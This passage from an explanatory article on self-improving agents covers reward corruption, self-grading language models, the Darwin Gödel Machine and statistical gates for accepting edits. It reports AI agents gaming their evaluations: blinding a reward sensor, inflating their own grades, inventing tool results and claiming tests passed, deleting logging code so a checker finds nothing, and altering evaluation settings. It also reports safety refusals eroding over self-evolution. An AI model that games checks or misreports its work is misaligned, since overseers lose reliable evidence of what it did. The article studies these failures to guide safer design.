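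The copy can also do lasting damage to the world it shares with the original. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box somewhere it can't be moved back from, or take a longer route that keeps it movable. The reward depends only on reaching the goal and the number of steps taken. A separate score, which the agent never receives, subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Both agents they tested, Rainbow and A2C, ignored what happened to the box. In a trial, the original would also miss such damage, because it records only the copy's reward.

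Damage that does affect reward may come too late to change the trial's result. In Miles's house of cleaning robots, every robot receives a reward of 4 when the coffee is filled, and a robot that sweeps on the kitchen counter breaks the pot. Suppose one robot's copy tests longer legs that let it climb onto the counter. If the coffee is filled every 100 steps and the copy breaks the pot at step 950 of the trial, the copy has collected nine of the ten coffee rewards. Losing the tenth may not be enough to make the copy fail the trial. But once the pot is broken, no robot in the house can earn a coffee reward, even if the original refuses the legs.

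Miles proposes adding methods that discourage an agent from permanently losing access to reward. Many such methods compare an action's results with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Leike and colleagues warn that this comparison is a poor guide when doing nothing would lead to a bad result.

### Gains that exist only in the reward

A modification can also pass a trial because it corrupts the measurement of reward. The delusion box is an idealised example, and Leike and colleagues' tomato-watering environment shows the same problem on a grid.

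The agent waters a tomato plant by walking onto its cell. At each step, every watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent receives a reward for each plant that looks watered. When the agent has the bucket over its head, all the plants look watered, so it gets the maximum reward. The hidden score counts the plants that really are watered. Both Rainbow and A2C learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

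The bucket would also win a trial on a copy. Suppose there are ten plants, and the original waters each of them once every ten steps. A plant watered k steps ago is still wet with probability 0.97^k, so the average share of wet plants is

(1 − 0.97¹⁰) / (10 × 0.03) ≈ 0.875.

The copy starts with ten wet plants, puts on the bucket and waters nothing for 1,000 steps. The same formula, with 1,000 steps instead of 10, gives an average share of wet plants of about 0.033.

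| | Plants that look watered | Plants that are watered |
|---|---|---|
| Original without the bucket | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Copy with the bucket | 10 | 0.33 |

The copy wins 10 to 8.75 while nearly all the plants dry out. A longer trial would only make the original more certain that the bucket helps.

The original could avoid this mistake by counting the watered plants itself, since it isn't wearing the bucket. Just-copy-it does not use this advantage of testing on a copy, because its original reads only the copy's reward. Counting them works only if the original can see the plants and knows how to judge them. If a better camera let the copy find dry plants that the original could not see, the original would misjudge a real improvement.

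#### Language models that grade themselves

In November 2025, Africa and Ting tested what happens when a learner controls its own reward by training two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, 2026). "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

The models had three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds and made answers more likely if they earned more than the recent average. Africa and Ting compared three conditions:

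| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | An external measure of accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama summarised articles in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. If a modification moved a copy from Control to Selfgrade, the copy would easily win its trial even though its summaries had become worse.

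The Honest condition shows how much of this effect comes from the reward. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so the models were already overconfident, and control over the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, the excess in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. In the Honest condition, the excess was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic, where the correct answer is clear.

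A model could inflate its own grades and still do the task. Mistral answered about 75% of the arithmetic questions correctly while overgrading itself.

Africa and Ting also proved that manipulation is the best policy under simple conditions. Suppose honest work earns an average of at most r per step, where r is less than 1, and the agent can always give itself the maximum reward of 1. Manipulation at any step then beats honest work by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. The experiments used only small models and a very simple form of manipulation, so they don't show how often larger models would find subtler forms.

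#### Why the problem does not arise in Miles's model

In Miles's model, reward depends on the true state of the environment, and no action can corrupt it. If the tomato garden worked this way, the copy with the bucket would earn 0.33 per step instead of 10, and just-copy-it would reject the bucket.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward channel cannot be corrupted. Miles lists this among the assumptions that fail in practice, but keeps it for compatibility with existing methods. Miles acknowledges this limitation and notes that the environment has no "reward station" that an agent could visit and destroy. Agents that instead maximise the reading of a "reward sensor", which Miles also mentions, could be fooled by a change to that sensor.

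On a real computer, an evaluator program has to calculate the reward and store the result. A file that changed the evaluator could make a copy look successful even if the copy had sorted nothing. The designer would therefore have to keep the evaluator out of the copy's reach.

#### Losses that the reward leaves out

Even an accurate reward can omit something important. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that draws up strategies from its past attempts and uses them in later tasks. Before it had collected any strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds on ordinary programming problems, it refused 54.4%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A trial that scored only ordinary programming would not have measured this change.

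An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue a high score against the user's interests. In one example, a customer-service agent learned that refunds led to good ratings and began offering them to customers who had not asked. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which past success suggested a harmful shortcut. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases.

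This kind of harm can build up gradually. Shao and colleagues also trained two models on tasks the models had written themselves, and tested their safety every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined over the whole period. An agent that compared each version only with the one before it might see almost no change, so it would also need to compare each new version with the original.

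## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code and test the result

Miles's agents come across modifications by accident, but an agent built on a language model can write them itself. Such an agent consists of the model and a harness, the ordinary code around the model that supplies instructions, runs tools and stores memory. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that changes to the harness are typically faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

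A language-model agent that rewrites its own code avoids two difficulties of just-copy-it. It needs no modification sensor for edits it proposed itself, and it can copy itself by copying a folder. It still has to find out whether an edit helps.

### Proof instead of a trial

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would use proofs, rather than trials, to decide whether to rewrite its code. Its initial program has one part that acts on the environment, which can be any ordinary learning method, and another that searches for candidate rewrites and proofs about them. To justify a rewrite, a proof must show that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. In the standard case, utility is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, the resources that computation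 uses and whatever is known about the environment.

"Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing to search for rewrites. Suppose the expected total reward is 100 if the machine never changes, 110 with the rewrite it has just found, and 120 if it searches further. The machine rejects the rewrite, whereas just-copy-it would accept any change that beat its own record. Schmidhuber proved that, as a result, every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching.

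The machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove. Some cannot be proved at all, because every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as Kurt Gödel showed. Others would take too long to prove. The axioms must also be true of the real machine. If they leave out a process that can overwrite its memory, the machine can validly prove from them that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

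Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, giving a coding agent another tool may not help, even if it seems certain to, because the effect depends on how the agent's language model was trained. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks. Their system starts with one coding agent and repeats five steps:

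1. **Selection.** The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. **Diagnosis.** A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log of a task it failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Editing.** The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Testing.** The child attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. **Storage.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

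The language model inside the agents never changes. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Later agents could view selected lines and replace a single passage, and some made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

A child's score affects how often it becomes a parent. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its weight in the draw is

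w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.1, about twice the 0.047 of an agent that solves 20% and has none. Once the first agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below the second agent's.

A wrong verdict therefore does less harm than in just-copy-it. A harmful edit adds a branch to the archive, and the parent is still available for another attempt. Two ancestors of the best agent on the first benchmark scored lower than their own parents.

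The system tests agents in stages to save money. Each new agent first attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python projects, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. An agent attempts 200 tasks in total if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two. If the tasks were a random sample, the score of an agent that solves half of them would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

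Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tried versions with parts of the method removed. The table gives the best scores on the tasks used during each run:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
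| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

One full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result does not depend on one lucky run.

The Polyglot scores also show how selection inflates a measured gain, since the agent with the highest of many noisy scores tends to have benefited from chance as well as ability. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in selecting it, but 30.7% of the whole benchmark. The first agent solved 14.2% of the whole benchmark, so the improvement there was 16.5 points instead of 24.

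Much of the gain carried over to other language models and benchmarks. The harness developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks when it ran on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the first harness. It also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. The harness developed on Polyglot transferred less well. It solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%, and with two other language models it improved the Polyglot score by just over one point.

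The method assumes that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later paper on the same kind of system, reports that this is not always true and proposes judging an agent by its descendants' scores instead of its own.

### Whether agents learn from the failures they see

The diagnosis step suggests that these agents improve by studying their mistakes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this with the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the system diagnoses a failed task, it picks that task at random from the parent's failures. If the choice of task made no difference, the child would solve that task about as often as the other tasks its parent failed.

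Across 145 edits, the children solved the diagnosed task 8.3% of the time and the other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The difference of −3.3 points has a 95% confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.0, so there is no evidence of an advantage for the diagnosed task. The test would have had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of 10 points. The diagnosis may still have been useful, because its instructions called for a general improvement, and an edit that fixed every failure equally often would help without favouring the diagnosed task.

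Individual edits did little on average. A typical edit in the SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. He then simulated the run with edits whose true effects averaged zero but varied as widely as the real ones. Under the same selection rules, the best simulated agent reached a median score of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Without an archive, the simulated median was 24% and the real score was 23%.

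Selection among undirected edits is therefore enough to explain the rise. The simulation suggests that the tests may matter more than the diagnoses, but it doesn't prove that the rise happened this way, because its settings came from the same runs.

Zhang and colleagues attributed the full system's advantage over the version with a fixed editor to improvements that build on one another. He found no sign that better agents made better edits. They did produce working child agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced one when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit.

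He also ran controlled experiments in which small language models revised their own written instructions. Qwen3-4B repaired a failed question 20 points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

Fixing one failure often caused others. In an earlier experiment, 14 of 27 revisions by Qwen3-4B corrected the answer to the question they were based on, but only 4 raised the overall score. On average the score fell by 19 points. Many revisions had rewritten a line that controlled the length and format of answers, so the model ran out of space or gave its answer in the wrong form. An agent that retested only the failed question would have accepted at least ten revisions that didn't raise the overall score.

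### A statistical gate for each edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine sets no limit on the risk of keeping a harmful edit. Sengupta's July 2026 architecture, which builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine, adds such a limit. Its language model stays fixed, but the system can change the harness and how often it uses each of several short strategy instructions.

For each proposed edit to the harness, the gate compares the current and edited versions in paired runs, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does, and calculates a lower confidence bound on the average gain that allows for repeated checking. It accepts the edit if

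lower bound on the gain − ε W₁ ≥ −tolerance.

W₁ measures how far apart the two versions' rewards are. The term ε W₁ is included because an edited agent's behaviour affects which situations it meets, so they may differ from those in the test. Sengupta has to choose ε in advance because no method estimates it reliably while the system runs. If the tolerance is above zero, the gate can accept a slightly harmful edit. When the evidence is too weak, the system keeps its current version, possibly indefinitely.

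Sengupta tested the architecture on 52 SWE-bench tasks. The comparison used the same harness with the new algorithms switched off:

| Language model | Tasks solved with the algorithms off | Tasks solved with the full suite |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 24 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 34 |

Sengupta left the confidence gate out of the "full suite" because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other algorithms together. The gains of 4 and 5 tasks are therefore not evidence that the gate helps.

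Both reported gains also come from single runs. In a separate run with GPT-5.5 and only the gate, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent was the same as the one with the algorithms off. It still solved 36 tasks instead of 29. This chance difference is larger than either reported gain, and Sengupta calls for repeated runs.

A rough calculation supports this. All the GPT-5.5 configurations solved the same 17 tasks and failed another 10, so their results varied on the other 25. If each of these 25 were a coin toss, the difference in score between two runs would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 25 × 0.25), or about 3.5 tasks.

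A test that needed far fewer resources was useful in the same system. Many proposed code changes failed because the text they were meant to replace did not match the file. An obvious fix was to remove the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines. The system tried this on 34 recorded failures and rejected it because it repaired none of them.

### Generating good edits and certifying them

A gate may accept no edits because none were good or because it could not detect the good ones. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. In their setting, the language model, the mix of user tasks and the reward for each output are fixed, and only the harness changes. The reward lies between 0 and 1, and J is its average over all user tasks.

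Let Z be the share of tasks the agent currently fails. Let L be the part of an edit's gain that comes from those tasks, and D the average size of its changes, up or down, on the tasks the agent already handles. Then

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z) D.

If the agent fails 40% of its tasks and an edit has L = 0.06 and D = 0.05, the average reward rises by at least 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. This bound is conservative because it treats every change on the successful tasks as a loss.

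Cai and colleagues call an edit "qualified" if L is above one threshold and D is below another. Let P be the probability that one attempt generates a qualified edit. Let P⁺ be the probability that it generates one that clears the thresholds by enough for the test to recognise it. If the agent makes N independent attempts, the probability R that it adopts a qualified edit satisfies

(1 − β) [1 − (1 − P⁺)^N] ≤ R ≤ 1 − (1 − P)^N,

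where β is the probability that at least one of the test's confidence intervals misses the true value.

The upper limit is the probability that the agent generates at least one qualified edit, because the test can only accept edits the agent has generated. The lower limit depends on how precise the test is. With P = 5%, P⁺ = 1%, β = 5% and 20 attempts, R lies between 17% and 64%. More test data would raise the lower limit by bringing P⁺ closer to P, but the upper limit rises only if the agent makes more attempts or generates better edits.

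In an experiment with data-science programming problems, the main obstacle appeared to be certifying edits. An agent generated 96 edits independently. The original test, on 48 tasks, accepted two of them, but a later audit found that 38.5% met the target. For two other ways of generating edits, the audit found that 26.0% and 34.4% met the target, and the original test accepted none.

These audit figures are uncertain, with an interval from 13.5% to 64.6% for the first. Fresh runs on the audit tasks confirmed that one edit the test had rejected was useful. The edit's estimated L was 0.146, above the required 0.05, but the lower confidence bound was only 0.038.

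Certification also takes more runs as an agent improves. If the agent's average reward is u below the maximum, no edit can gain more than u. Cai and colleagues proved that any test with a low error rate and a reasonable chance of accepting a real improvement must, in the worst case, run the edited agent at least Z/(10u) times on average. Halving u doubles this minimum.

### Gains that do not generalise

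Testing on more tasks reduces chance errors, but an agent can also change itself in ways that make a good test score less informative. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* gives the example of a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. The learner may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems to help.

A polynomial of degree d can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 different points. Suppose the learner has 20 examples with random labels. Its measured accuracy rises as the degree increases, and by degree 19 it can classify all 20 correctly. It will still get only about half of new examples right, because it has learned nothing that applies to new numbers.

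The VC dimension of a set of predictors is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. Here it is d + 1. The standard guarantee for a learner is that enough data will lead it close to the best available predictor, whatever the source of the data. The paper proves that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a fixed limit on the VC dimension of the set of all predictors it could ever reach.

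The limit has to cover all the predictors the agent can reach, taken together. An agent that stores one short table of answers can fit any short test if it can replace that table with any other, even though the agent is simple at any given moment.

The paper's safeguard relies on validation data kept separate from the training data. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same tasks to diagnose failures and to score the child agents, and the diagnosing model also receives the hidden tests for the failed task. An agent could in principle end up with answers written into its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

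An agent that loses the guarantee may still generalise to new tasks. The theorem's guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, and real tasks may be much easier than the worst of these. Without the guarantee, the designer has to check generalisation on fresh tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did with the full Polyglot benchmark.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

These methods all assume that the agent cannot alter its evaluator. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms assumes that only external inputs can change the memory cells that signal reward. Cai and colleagues assume a fixed reward. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can edit their own code but not the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Sengupta's agent guides its work with tests it writes from the problem description, and the official tests grade only the finished result.

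According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some newer systems, such as Hyperagents, also let the agent edit the procedure used to modify it. The more of the system an agent can change, the more carefully its designers have to separate the evaluator from the rest.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how the separation can fail. Their agents sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one case, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce this fault, scoring agents from 0 to 2 on three tasks.

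The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. To detect invented results, a checking program searched the model's own text for these markers. Finding one there would show that the model had imitated a tool call. The agents could not see the checking program while editing themselves, and they were instructed not to change the markers.

One agent scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing invented results from its output. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two edits, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the checker found nothing suspicious. The agent could still invent results. As with the bucket in the tomato garden, removing the code raised the score without improving the agent's work.

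The checking program was hidden and intact, but it relied on records produced by code the agent could edit. It would be safer for the program that runs the tools to keep its own record outside the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating less often when the checks were hidden from agents, but hiding them did not prevent it. They could identify the cheating because the archive kept every edit.

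Agents have also interfered with evaluations outside such experiments. In 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had changed evaluation settings, according to a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "AI #195" (November 2026).
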